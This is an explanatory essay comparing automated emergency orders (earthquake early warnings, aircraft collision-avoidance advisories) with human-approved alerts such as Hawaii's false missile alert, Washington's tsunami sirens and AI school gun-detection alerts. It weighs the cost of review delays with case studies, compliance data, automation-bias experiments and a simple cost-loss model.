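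According to Graff, ShakeAlert draws on nearly 1,700 stations in California, Oregon and Washington, and on some in neighbouring states. Its chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, says in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) that it needs data from at least four sensors, about 20 kilometres apart, to trigger an alert. According to the State of California's *California Earthquake Early Warning*, the MyShake app sends alerts to places expected to feel at least "weak" shaking, while Wireless Emergency Alerts require magnitude 5.0 and "light" shaking.

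An earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, on 9 December 2024 shows how little time there is for a person to approve an alert. According to ShakeAlert (2024), the first message, with an estimated magnitude of 5.7, went out 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began. By then, the shaking had spread 58 kilometres.

| Place | Distance from the earthquake | Time left when the first message went out |
|---|---|---|
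| Anywhere within 58 km | | None |
| Carson City | 63 km | About 2 seconds |
| Reno | 79 km | About 6 seconds |
| South Lake Tahoe | 85 km | About 8 seconds |

Delivering the alert to phones uses up some of this time. Even if a seismologist on duty had taken only ten seconds to check the data and approve the alert, all three towns would have felt the shaking before it was sent. At the same wave speed, Sacramento, 223 kilometres away, would still have had about 36 of its 46 seconds, but the shaking there was weak. Requiring approval therefore takes the warning away from the people who need it most. In a much larger earthquake, dangerous shaking would reach more distant cities, and some of them would still get a warning despite the delay, but the places nearest the source would not.

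### The false alert of 4 December 2025

Almost exactly a year later, at 8:06 a.m., ShakeAlert sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in the same part of Nevada, but this time no earthquake had occurred. USGS traced the error to several simultaneous faults. Three of the five stations involved produced false readings because communications between Reno and the data processing centres were malfunctioning. A fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth, in a built-up area, picked up local noise. The software had safeguards against such signals, but they "proved insufficient".

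Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, told Graff that a faulty power system at one station had played a role. Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab said the station had caused problems with data transmission, and that the system should have discarded the bad data.

The four-sensor rule exists because four sensors are very unlikely to fail independently at the same moment. But three of these stations failed because of a shared communications fault. Without them, there would have been only two bad readings, too few for an alert. A rule that counted stations on the same faulty link as one station might have prevented the false alert, but in areas with few stations it would also delay true alerts while the system waited for data from further away.

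Staff who monitor the system around the clock checked the data after the alert went out and found that the alert was false. The agency cancelled it several minutes after sending it, according to *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada* (Fang, 2025). If staff had to approve every alert before it was sent, they would probably have caught this error, but the true alert of 2024 would have reached Carson City and Reno too late.

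Lux said this was ShakeAlert's first false warning since it began issuing them in October 2019. The description of a news video on Dailymotion puts the number of true alerts at more than 170 but gives no source. If that is roughly right, fewer than 1 percent of alerts were false, compared with 74 percent of US tornado warnings. The gap is plausible because ShakeAlert detects earthquakes that have already started, whereas a tornado warning is a forecast.

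But one false alert in six years is too little data to estimate a reliable rate, and the count leaves out some unwanted alarms. Graff recalls that in 2023 MyShake woke its users at 3:19 a.m. with a test alert they had expected seven hours later. A spokesman blamed a mix-up over time zones.

After the December alert, scientists temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations from ShakeAlert. This prevented a repeat while they investigated, but presumably also made the system slower to detect a real earthquake there.

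### Real earthquakes, wrong magnitudes

An earthquake alert can be badly wrong even when there is an earthquake. At about 12:40 p.m. on 16 October 2026, the Japan Meteorological Agency's automatic system warned much of northern, eastern and central Japan of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake, which would have been the largest ever recorded. The actual earthquake had a magnitude of 6.9 and struck near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. According to AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026), the system had placed it near the Kuril Islands, and officials ruled out a cyberattack. The system estimates magnitude from the shaking at its sensors, so an error in location can cause an error in magnitude.

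Japan's weather agency mistakenly issued a magnitude 9.9 earthquake warning that forecast shaking of up to 7, the top of Japan's intensity scale. The strongest shaking recorded was 1. The agency cancelled the warning after eight minutes. Metropolis Japan's *Japan 9.9 Earthquake Alert Retracted After System Error* (2026) calls it the first public warning that Japan has cancelled. By then it had disrupted train services, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026).

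More data can quickly improve a false earthquake estimate, as happened in Sichuan, China, on 24 August 2026. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) gives the successive estimates for the earthquake, whose actual magnitude was 4.7.

| Seconds after the earthquake began | Estimated magnitude |
|---|---|
| 5 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 6.4 |
| 7 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 3.9 |

The Institute of Care-life, the disaster reduction laboratory that runs the network, sent the alert at five seconds. Waiting two more seconds would have prevented most of the alarm. Shaking travels about seven kilometres in that time at the wave speed in the Nevada example, so waiting would have widened the zone with no warning by about that distance. That is a small loss for most alerts, but in a real magnitude 7.7 earthquake, the people in that strip would be among those in the greatest danger. Designers can reasonably disagree about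 whether to wait two more seconds, but that is far too little time for a person to review an alert.

Even a fairly accurate alert may look wrong to the people who get it. On 24 June 2026, more than a million people in Northern California received an alert for a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County (CBS News, *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people*, 2026). The alert gave the magnitude as 6.0, and people in San Francisco felt little (Barmann, *Bay Area Wakes Up to Yet Another Earthquake Alert*, 2026). The threshold for sending alerts is set at weak shaking (ABC7 San Francisco, *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake*, 2026). Raising it would leave more people without a warning when the first estimate is too low.

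### Phones as earthquake sensors

Many countries with dangerous earthquakes have no dense network of seismometers. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses people's phones instead. A phone lying still can detect a P-wave with its accelerometer, the sensor it also uses to rotate the screen. The phone then sends a signal and its approximate location to a server, which compares signals from many phones to confirm the earthquake and estimate its size.

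Stogaitis (2025) reports in *Android Earthquake Alerts* that Android's network had issued alerts for more than 2,000 earthquakes by July 2025. He says 2.5 billion people have access to an earthquake early warning system, up from 250 million in 2019, largely because of Android. Users get a "Be Aware" message when the system forecasts light shaking. For stronger shaking, a "Take Action" alert fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm, even on a phone set to Do Not Disturb.

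Only three of the 1,279 events that led to alerts up to March 2024 were false, according to *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (Timmer, 2025). Thunderstorms caused two of them. The third occurred when an alert from a different warning system made a great many phones vibrate at once. Having many sensors gave little protection when one cause affected them all, as in Nevada.

The worst failure came at 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023, when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Turkey and Google's system estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. The earthquake released tens of thousands of times more energy than one of that size. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that ten million people could have received a Take Action alert, with up to 35 seconds of warning, but the system sent only 469. About half a million people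 got the quieter message, which would not have woken someone whose phone was on Do Not Disturb. The system sent 8,158 Take Action alerts for a second large earthquake that day. The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people.

A false alarm ratio cannot reveal a failure like this, because the earthquake was real and the system did send alerts. Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system had "performed well", and its researchers published the details more than two years after the disaster. When they re-ran the first earthquake with a revised algorithm, it generated ten million Take Action alerts. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a good result in a new earthquake would be, because they revised the algorithm after seeing how it failed in this one.

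The system did much better in a magnitude 6.2 earthquake off Turkey's Marmara coast in April 2025. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that it detected the earthquake in 5.31 seconds and alerted over 16 million users, with 90 percent true positives and 99 percent precision. The median warning before weak shaking was 56 seconds, though people near the source had less. This earthquake was far smaller than the one the system misjudged in 2023, so the result doesn't show that Google has solved the problem with the very largest earthquakes.

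### What people do after an earthquake alert

By July 2025, more than 1.5 million users had answered the survey attached to Google's alerts. Stogaitis reports that 85 percent found the alert very helpful, as did 79 percent of those who felt no shaking, which is some reassurance about alerts like the one for Mendocino County. Among people who received a Take Action alert, the most common response was to drop, cover and hold on.

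These answers come only from people who received an alert and chose to reply, so they leave out anyone the system missed and anyone too badly hurt to answer. Many alerts also arrive late. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that 36 percent of respondents got the alert before they felt shaking, 28 percent during it and 23 percent afterwards. Even so, 84 percent said they would trust the system more next time, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Android earthquake early warning system proves effective on smartphones*.

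Videos are better evidence of what people actually do, and people posted hundreds after two powerful earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026. In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), Mostafa Mousavi, who works on the system for Google, describes alerts arriving 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking. The people in the videos look at their phones and then rush outside rather than "drop, cover and hold on". Running out can put people under falling masonry, though it may be wise if the building is weak and the door is close. These people complied with the warning but chose the protective action themselves. The videos are also not a fair sample, because people who slept through the alert had no reaction to post.

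### How TCAS gives orders to two aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, is a cockpit device that works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio interrogations to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their replies to calculate each aircraft's distance and altitude, and how soon the two aircraft could meet. Pilots usually get a traffic advisory first, which prompts them to look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, they get a resolution advisory (RA), which is an order to change or limit their vertical speed, such as "climb" or "descend".

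When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages to make their orders compatible. If one selects a climb, the other selects a descent. Each unit reassesses the situation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse its order. A climb or descent order usually requires about 1,500 feet per minute, and a pilot normally has five seconds to start responding. This leaves no time for a controller to approve the order, and the controller's information would be older anyway, because a radar picture refreshes only every few seconds.

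An order to climb is safe partly because the other aircraft is not climbing too. A pilot who descends instead therefore endangers both aircraft, including the one whose crew is obeying.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller, who was working alone, noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS, the automated collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, and all 71 people aboard died, many of them children.

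The controller did not know about the TCAS orders and repeated his instruction to descend. The Tupolev crew obeyed him while the Boeing crew obeyed TCAS, and the aircraft collided. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have passed safely. They would probably also have missed each other if neither had had TCAS, since the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended.

The danger was already known, and in the same month *ACAS Bulletin 1*, from Europe's air traffic management organisation, EUROCONTROL, described incidents in which pilots had manoeuvred against their RAs and warned that this eroded the safety benefit. But the international rules and the Tupolev operator's manuals did not make clear enough which instruction took priority. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) changed its procedures so that pilots must follow an RA even if a controller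 tells them to do the opposite. The remaining exception, according to the pilots' group OPSGROUP, is when something more dangerous threatens the aircraft, such as high ground or a stall. Pilots must also report the RA to the controller, who then stops giving that aircraft instructions that would interfere with the RA.

A written rule did not stop pilots from responding wrongly to TCAS orders. Learmount, an aviation journalist, describes how the pilot of an Airbus A319 converging with a Boeing 767 disregarded a "descend" order and followed air traffic control instead. In another incident, the order was "adjust vertical speed", which always means to climb or descend more slowly. The pilot climbed faster instead, and passed 2.4 kilometres from a Fokker 100 at the same height. Later versions of TCAS replaced that phrase with "level off", which is much harder to misunderstand.

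### How often pilots follow the order

The best measurements come from *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a EUROCONTROL study of a year's radar data covering more than nine million flight hours over western and central Europe. The study assessed pilots' responses to 1,176 first orders that lasted at least eight seconds, using two methods. Method A checked whether the aircraft had reached the vertical speed that official guidance requires. Method B also allowed for the pilot's reaction time and for how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed.

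| | Followed correctly after 8 seconds | Followed correctly after 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 38% | 55% |
| Method B | 55% | 54% |
| Method B, including weak responses in the right direction | 86% | 82% |

The choice of method matters a great deal. If a pilot climbing at 2,500 feet per minute is ordered to level off, takes five seconds to react and then slows the climb at the normal rate for three seconds, the aircraft will still be climbing at about 1,050 feet per minute. Method B allows for this, unlike Method A. Method A also classed 34 percent of responses as being in the opposite direction. OPSGROUP repeats this figure as if a third of crews had flown the wrong way, but Michalski and Drozdowski themselves think the method probably over-counts these cases.

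However, pilots correctly followed at most 33 percent of "climb" and "descend" orders under either method, whether after 8, 12 or 16 seconds. Under Method B, about 40 percent of pilots moved the right way but too weakly, and only about 5 percent went the opposite way. Weak responses matter because the study found that correct responses increased the vertical distance between the aircraft.

Pilots' own reports suggest higher compliance than the radar study does. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*, a voluntary survey drew 3,800 replies from 90 countries and led to an estimate that pilots don't follow about 11 percent of orders. The results probably differ because the two studies measure different things. Most pilots who responded too weakly would presumably say that they had followed the order. By Method B, about 14 percent of responses after eight seconds were neither correct nor weak,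 which is close to the survey estimate.

In more than 70 percent of the cases where a pilot didn't follow an order for a reason that doesn't count as valid, the reason was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. EUROCONTROL's *Network Manager Operational Safety Study* (2017) also describes incidents in which pilots relied on their own eyesight or on the controller. US practice gives pilots some latitude to rely on sight if they have definitely identified the aircraft and can be sure of staying clear. But a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and cannot see what order the other crew has just received. Seeing the other aircraft also doesn't explain every failure to comply, since Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance at high altitudes too, where pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft in time. They couldn't determine the reasons from their radar data.

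Lack of practice may be one of them. The study recorded 1,256 first orders in nine million flight hours, about one every 7,000 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year in that airspace would receive one roughly every nine years. Pilots therefore have to get most of their experience in simulators. But according to SKYbrary, training covers the more demanding orders, which require crossing another aircraft's altitude, only about 30 percent of the time.

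In a simulator experiment at Georgia Tech, Pritchett and Fleming (2013, *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*) found that pilots complied for an average of 96.6 percent of an order's duration, but complied fully in only 68 percent of runs. A training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Flying the order automatically increased full compliance overall, but greatly reduced the time in compliance for one of the orders to cross the other aircraft's altitude.

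Airbus has nevertheless equipped its A380 and A350 to fly the manoeuvre without any action by the pilot, partly because it feared that crews would react too slowly or incorrectly, according to 50skyshades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*. Airbus also describes a function that reduces the number of orders in busy airspace. This should help because about 65 percent of the orders in the radar study were to level off. Those orders typically arise when an aircraft approaches its assigned height quickly with another aircraft at the next level, and many of these pairs would have stayed apart anyway.

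### What makes these orders acceptable

The two systems share six conditions, although they meet some of them only in part.

| Condition | Earthquake alerts | TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Very short lead time | Seconds, or a minute or more far from the source | About five seconds to begin responding |
| A few simple actions | Drop, cover and hold on | Climb, descend, level off or control vertical speed |
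| Little harm if the order is wrong | True of getting under a desk, less so of stopping trains | Usually a small change of height |
| Measured performance | Good records of false alerts, weak evidence on what people do | Radar records of how pilots respond |
| Training | Drills in some places | Required for crews, but uneven |
| A known issuer | A public agency, a company or a laboratory | Equipment in the pilot's own cockpit, under international rules |

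Earthquake alerts leave too little time for human approval, but the lead time isn't equally short for everyone who gets one. People 200 kilometres away could wait several seconds for a better estimate and still have time to take cover. A system could use a lower threshold for alerting places close to the source and a higher one further out. This might have spared most of Japan the warning in October, at least if the estimate improved as quickly as it did in Sichuan.

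The cost–loss rule weighs the harm a wrong order does against the harm a correct one could prevent. The harm from a wrong order depends on what people do in response, which may be to run down a staircase, and on which machines act on the same alert. A sharp TCAS manoeuvre can also injure passengers or cabin crew who are standing.

Evidence on compliance is better for TCAS than for earthquake alerts because radar records every response. Earthquake agencies can't observe millions of people at home, so they rely largely on surveys and videos. Much of the published evidence on Android alerts also comes from Google, which issues them. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, told the BBC that being "very transparent about how well it works is absolutely critical", and worried that some countries might not build their own warning systems because Google has one. Google says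 its alerts only supplement national systems, but in a country without a national system, there is nothing for them to supplement.

Reliance on automated orders is also a problem in the cockpit. Michalski and Drozdowski found that TCAS was not working on 1.4 percent of airline flights over two weeks and was set to a mode that gives no orders on another 0.6 percent. In that mode the display still shows surrounding traffic, so a crew may not notice that TCAS will give them no orders.

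Aviation also has a clear rule about whose instruction comes first, which earthquake warning systems largely lack. Such a rule matters less for earthquakes, because two alerts will usually call for the same action. But where Google's alerts operate alongside a national system, a person may receive an alert from one and not the other. Taking cover is the sensible choice, and people would be more likely to do it if the agencies had told them beforehand not to wait for a second alert.

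## What human sign-off catches and what it costs

Earthquake alerts and collision-avoidance orders go out without approval because nobody could give it in time. Most other urgent instructions allow at least a few minutes, and the usual safeguard is human sign-off, which requires a person to approve an instruction before it goes out. How well this works depends on what that person does. People were part of the process in all four failures below, but the failures happened in different ways.

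| Case | What people did | What would have revealed the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, January 2018 | One officer took a drill for an attack and sent a missile alert alone | Asking a colleague in the same room |
| Kenwood High School, Maryland, October 2025 | Reviewers cancelled a false gun alert, but the principal reported it anyway | The cancellation on the principal's phone |
| Lawton Chiles Middle School, Florida, December 2025 | Reviewers approved a false gun alert | A closer look at the same image |
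| Washington State, November 2026 | Staff set off tsunami sirens before they understood a bulletin | The list of places the bulletin covered |

### One officer in Hawaii

Hawaii's false missile alert began with a surprise drill at a shift change, according to *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, Wiley's (2018) minute-by-minute account to the FCC. At 8:05 a.m., the night supervisor phoned the day shift, pretending to be the military's Pacific Command, and played a recording to three officers. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the sentence "this is not a drill". The officer at the alerting terminal later said he had heard only that sentence. The day supervisor had misunderstood which shift the drill was for, so he wasn't there to oversee it.

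The officer chose the live missile alert from a menu that also contained the test versions, then clicked yes when prompted to confirm. The same prompt appeared before tests, and it didn't show him the text again. A prompt like this can catch a misclick, but it won't stop someone who is mistakenly sure of their choice.

Nothing required the officer who sent the alert to ask anyone else. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate hearing that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert, because the officer who sent it was the only one who thought the attack was real. That is probably right, but it was partly luck that his colleagues had understood the recording, since all three had heard the same one. A call to the real Pacific Command would have been a better check. When the agency contacted it at 8:10, Pacific Command already knew there had been no launch.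 There would have been time for a call of a minute or two even with a missile 12 to 15 minutes away.

People further down the chain could also have held the alert back. According to McGinnis, some broadcasters didn't relay it because they hadn't set their equipment to forward such messages automatically. The authorities treated this as a fault to fix. They were right in the case of a real missile, but the fix also means that nobody at those stations can now stop a false alert.

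### Thirty-eight minutes to correct it

The agency knew almost immediately that it had made a mistake.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:08 | His own phone sounds, and the room learns that the alert is public |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that it is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission, which doesn't remove the alert from phones |
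| 8:20 | It posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss sending a correction to phones |
| 8:30 | They call the federal agency FEMA to confirm which type of message to use |
| 8:31 | An official starts writing the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones, television and radio |

At least 36 of the 38 minutes therefore passed after the director knew the truth. Very little of that time went on getting approval, since everyone on the call agreed within 45 seconds once FEMA answered. The agency spent far longer working out that it should use the same channel as the false alert, and then another 14 minutes preparing and sending a message it could have written months earlier. The governor also lost time because he didn't know his Twitter password.

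The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it. Hawaii now requires two officers to validate every alert and test, and it has a correction ready to send. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018) reports that the FCC advised other agencies to have more than one qualified person check any alert that would reach a large share of the population, to write a procedure for false alerts, and to send corrections over the same system that sent the false alert.

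### The tsunami sirens in Washington

Almost nine years later, Washington State had a two-person procedure but no plan for correcting a false alarm. At 7:08 p.m. on 29 November 2026, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck near Alaska's Aleutian Islands. Six minutes later, the National Tsunami Warning Center issued a bulletin that warned parts of Alaska but not Washington, and said it was still evaluating the danger to other coasts. Staff at Washington's alert centre then set off all 121 sirens on the state's coast, according to The Sequim Post's *False Tsunami Alarm Exposes Gap in Washington's Emergency Warning Procedures* (2026).

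Under the state's procedures, at least two people should review a bulletin together before they decide. A spokeswoman, Karina Shagren, said the state was still investigating whether that had happened. She told reporters that staff had "the absolute best intentions" and had activated the sirens before fully understanding the warning, according to OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026). If only one person read the bulletin, staff under pressure didn't follow the procedure. If two people read it, either both made the same mistake or one deferred to the other.

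Staff had plenty of time to understand the warning. A state analysis of a magnitude 9.2 earthquake near Kodiak Island found that the first waves would take more than three hours to reach towns on Washington's outer coast. Waves from the Aleutians, which are further away, would take longer. A five-minute call to the warning centre would have used less than 3 percent of the lead time.

Hurrying makes more sense for an earthquake just off Washington's coast than for a distant one, because people could have well under an hour to reach high ground. The state's procedures put speed first to give residents as much time as possible to evacuate, and staff sound the sirens before they notify local emergency managers. A separate, slower procedure for distant earthquakes would be safer.

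Residents of Ilwaco described gridlock and minor collisions as people drove uphill after the false alarm. Grays Harbor County's emergency line received more than 900 calls, according to KIRO 7's *Grays Harbor County says tsunami sirens sounded in error after Alaska earthquake* (2026). Clallam County's emergency managers learned of the alarm by hearing it, had to find out for themselves that there was no threat, and posted an all-clear at 8:23 p.m., 69 minutes after the bulletin. The state had no procedure for telling people the sirens were a mistake, although the FCC had recommended one to every state in 2018.

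### A cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, reviewers quickly cancelled a false gun alert, but police still drew their guns on a student. Omnilert software, which scans the school district's cameras for firearms, flagged Taki Allen at 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025 while he was holding a bag of crisps. Safety staff looked at the image and cancelled the alert within two minutes, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). But at 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first officers arrived at 7:23.

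The principal had received the alert at the same time as the reviewers. The district says principals get these alerts only for awareness, but it is hard to treat an alert showing a possible gunman at your own school as background information.

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture on a phone. This can cause a user to overlook the later text canceling the alert. The principal then tried to reach the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after talking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The district said it had trained its principals before it turned the system on, but had no attendance records to prove it.

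The same investigation provides the best figures on how many alerts review can filter out. Omnilert has sent the district's staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 percent required staff to contact the police. If there were 3,000 alerts, reviewers spared the district's schools at least 2,970 visits from officers expecting a gunman, any of which could have gone as badly as the one at Kenwood.

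However, the figure doesn't show how many of the remaining alerts involved a real gun, or whether reviewers ever cancelled an alert that did. The district might never find out about such a mistake if nobody fired the gun.

### An approved gun alert in Florida

On 9 December 2025, software from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. ZeroEyes employs people with military or police experience to review each image before the company alerts a school. They approved this one, and the school went into lockdown. An officer searched the classrooms until dispatchers looked more closely at the image and told him the supposed rifle might be a band instrument. He found the student in the band room with a clarinet, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025).

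The police report makes the mistake easier to understand. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025) describes a boy dressed for a themed school day in camouflage and a tactical vest, holding the clarinet like a shouldered rifle. Someone in the school office could easily have explained the costume, but a reviewer at the company's headquarters had only the picture.

Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, told the Post, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school." He said that school officials want an alert if there is a fraction of a doubt. The cost–loss rule may support him, because even a small chance of a school shooting justifies a great deal of disruption. But acting on an alert also creates a risk that an armed officer shoots a child with a clarinet. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union said that if a computer tells a reviewer that an object is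 a gun and that seconds matter, the reviewer will lean towards calling it a gun. The approval then adds little to the software's detection.

Outsiders can't tell how often this happens. ZeroEyes said it had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but Jacobs notes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the company has published little about its accuracy or false alarms. A school can't work out how much the reviewers add without knowing how many images they see, how many they reject and how many of the alerts they approve are wrong.

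Reviewers also can't catch a gun that the software never flags. In January 2025, a student killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, where the gun-detection system missed the weapon because he was too far from the cameras. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reports that making a detector less sensitive to avoid false alarms makes such misses more likely. Human review allows a more sensitive setting because people can discard the extra false alerts, but they then have more alerts to check.

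### When approval comes too late

A false alert is public within seconds, but a delay in approving a real one goes unnoticed until people ask why they never got it. On 29 October 2024, floods killed more than 220 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. The regional government sent its first phone alert at 8:11 p.m., after water had filled streets and garages in many towns. An hour and a half before that alert, the mayor of Carlet had told residents to go to upper floors, advice the alert didn't include, according to Marco (2026), in *Una alcaldesa del PP presume ante la jueza de haber alertado*.

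An investigating judge has since examined why the alert came so late. *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso* (Barrionuevo, 2026) reports that she believes a message telling people to go upstairs could have saved lives. RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026) reports that she sees clear signs that the region's two former emergency chiefs, Salomé Pradas and Emilio Argüeso, could have prevented deaths in the district of La Torre. The case is still open, and no court has convicted either of them.

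The two former chiefs disagree about who should have directed the response and who had the power to activate the alerts, according to El Plural's *Pradas y Argüeso se enfrentan en los tribunales* (2026). Each has a legal interest in blaming the other. Still, if a court has to establish who could activate the alerts, the people in the room that evening may well not have known either.

Waiting for approval didn't produce a better message. The alert told people to avoid travelling anywhere in the province. The judge considers staying put the wrong advice for people on ground floors and in garages, according to Marco (2026) in *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"*.

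During the July 2025 floods in central Texas, a firefighter asked at 4:22 a.m. for an alert telling residents of Hunt, a riverside community in Kerr County, to find higher ground. The dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. The San Antonio television station KSAT obtained audio of the exchange. Residents reported receiving the alert, which went out through the subscription service CodeRED, more than an hour later. The firefighter had already seen a road under water, so the supervisor's review seems unlikely to have added anything.

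West Altadena waited longer for its evacuation order, which Los Angeles County issued after 3 a.m., almost nine hours after the Eaton Fire started. Around midnight, a member of the fire department's field staff had suggested evacuating the foothills to the west, according to the independent review for the county. The suggestion had to go through a command post to the people who could issue an order, a slow process that the review criticised.

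Curry and McKinney (2026), in *No warning*, blame the delays in Los Angeles on a fragmented system run by local governments, and call for a national one under federal leadership. A national system might give small counties better software and overnight staff. But it could put the person who approves an alert further from the firefighters at the fire, so it would have to let local staff send alerts themselves.

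### Whether a second person catches the mistake

Officials often respond to a false alert by adding another person, but experiments give little evidence that a second person watching the same machine reduces mistakes. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared pairs of students with students working alone in a flight simulation. The pairs made errors of omission and commission just as often. Warning participants about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier and colleagues repeated the comparison with professional pilots and found that a second crew member made no difference either.

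One reason may be that people work less hard when someone else is doing the same job. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) had people monitor an automated system either alone or with a partner who had the same task. Those with a partner checked the automation less often and caught fewer of its failures. Even when the failures caught by both partners were combined, pairs did no better than a single person.

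The same thing can happen when the partner is a machine. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 people to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half saw boards that a robot had apparently already inspected. Late in the task, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of them on average, and those who followed the robot found 3.3. Those who followed the robot had looked over almost as much of each board as those working alone, so they seem to have looked without really expecting to find anything.

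Reviewers, like baggage screeners, also risk missing real threats because they see so few. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered pictures for a particular kind of object. They missed 7 percent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Baltimore County's reviewers cancel more than 99 of every 100 alerts, and that kind of work teaches people to expect to find nothing. But they have the advantage of software that shows them where to look.

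How much work a refusal creates also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review suggestions from an AI. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more of the AI's mistakes. An emergency system that requires a written justification to reject an alert, but only a click to approve one, would probably have the same effect.

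These experiments explain why a second signature can add so little protection, although no lives depended on the tasks and a warning officer about to alert a whole state would surely concentrate harder than a student at a screen. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves one false alert in ten. Two reviewers who judge independently would both approve only one in 100. If the second trusts the first, the figure stays at one in ten and the second review only delays the alert.

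### When a check is worth the delay

The cost–loss rule can be extended to cover a reviewer. As before, p is the chance that an alert is real and C is the cost of acting on it. Let L₀ be the loss that people avoid if the alert goes out immediately. On average, sending it without a check is worth

pL₀ − C

Checking takes time, so the loss people can still avoid falls to L₁. The reviewer approves a share s of real alerts and a share f of false ones. Each real alert that gets through is worth L₁ − C, each false one costs C, and a rejected alert changes nothing. Checking first is therefore worth

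ps(L₁ − C) − (1 − p)fC

Suppose C is 1 and L₀ is 10, and the reviewer approves 95 percent of real alerts and 10 percent of false ones. The answer then depends on how doubtful the alert is and how fast the danger is approaching.

| | Doubtful alert, slow danger | Likely alert, fast danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is real (p) | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Loss still avoidable after the check (L₁) | 8 | 2 |
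| Value of sending now | −0.10 | 8.00 |
| Value of checking first | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Sending every alert does more harm than good in the left-hand column, and adding a reviewer makes the system useful. In the right-hand column, checking removes almost nine tenths of the benefit.

These examples change two things at once, so it helps to work out the best choice for every value of p. Never sending this kind of alert is also an option, with a value of zero.

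| Loss still avoidable after the check | Never send | Check first | Send now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no delay) | Below 1.2% | 1.2% to 67% | Above 67% |
| 8 | Below 1.5% | 1.5% to 28% | Above 28% |
| 2 | Below 9.5% | 9.5% to 10.1% | Above 10.1% |

A check that uses up most of the lead time is almost never the best choice, and even an instant check isn't always worthwhile. If an alert is 90 percent likely to be real, the reviewer will do more harm by wrongly rejecting real alerts than good by stopping the few false ones.

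The Washington sirens belong in the middle column of this table. The bulletin didn't name Washington, so a tsunami there was unlikely, and a few minutes' delay would have made almost no difference. The request from Hunt belongs in the right column, because someone had seen the water and it was rising quickly.

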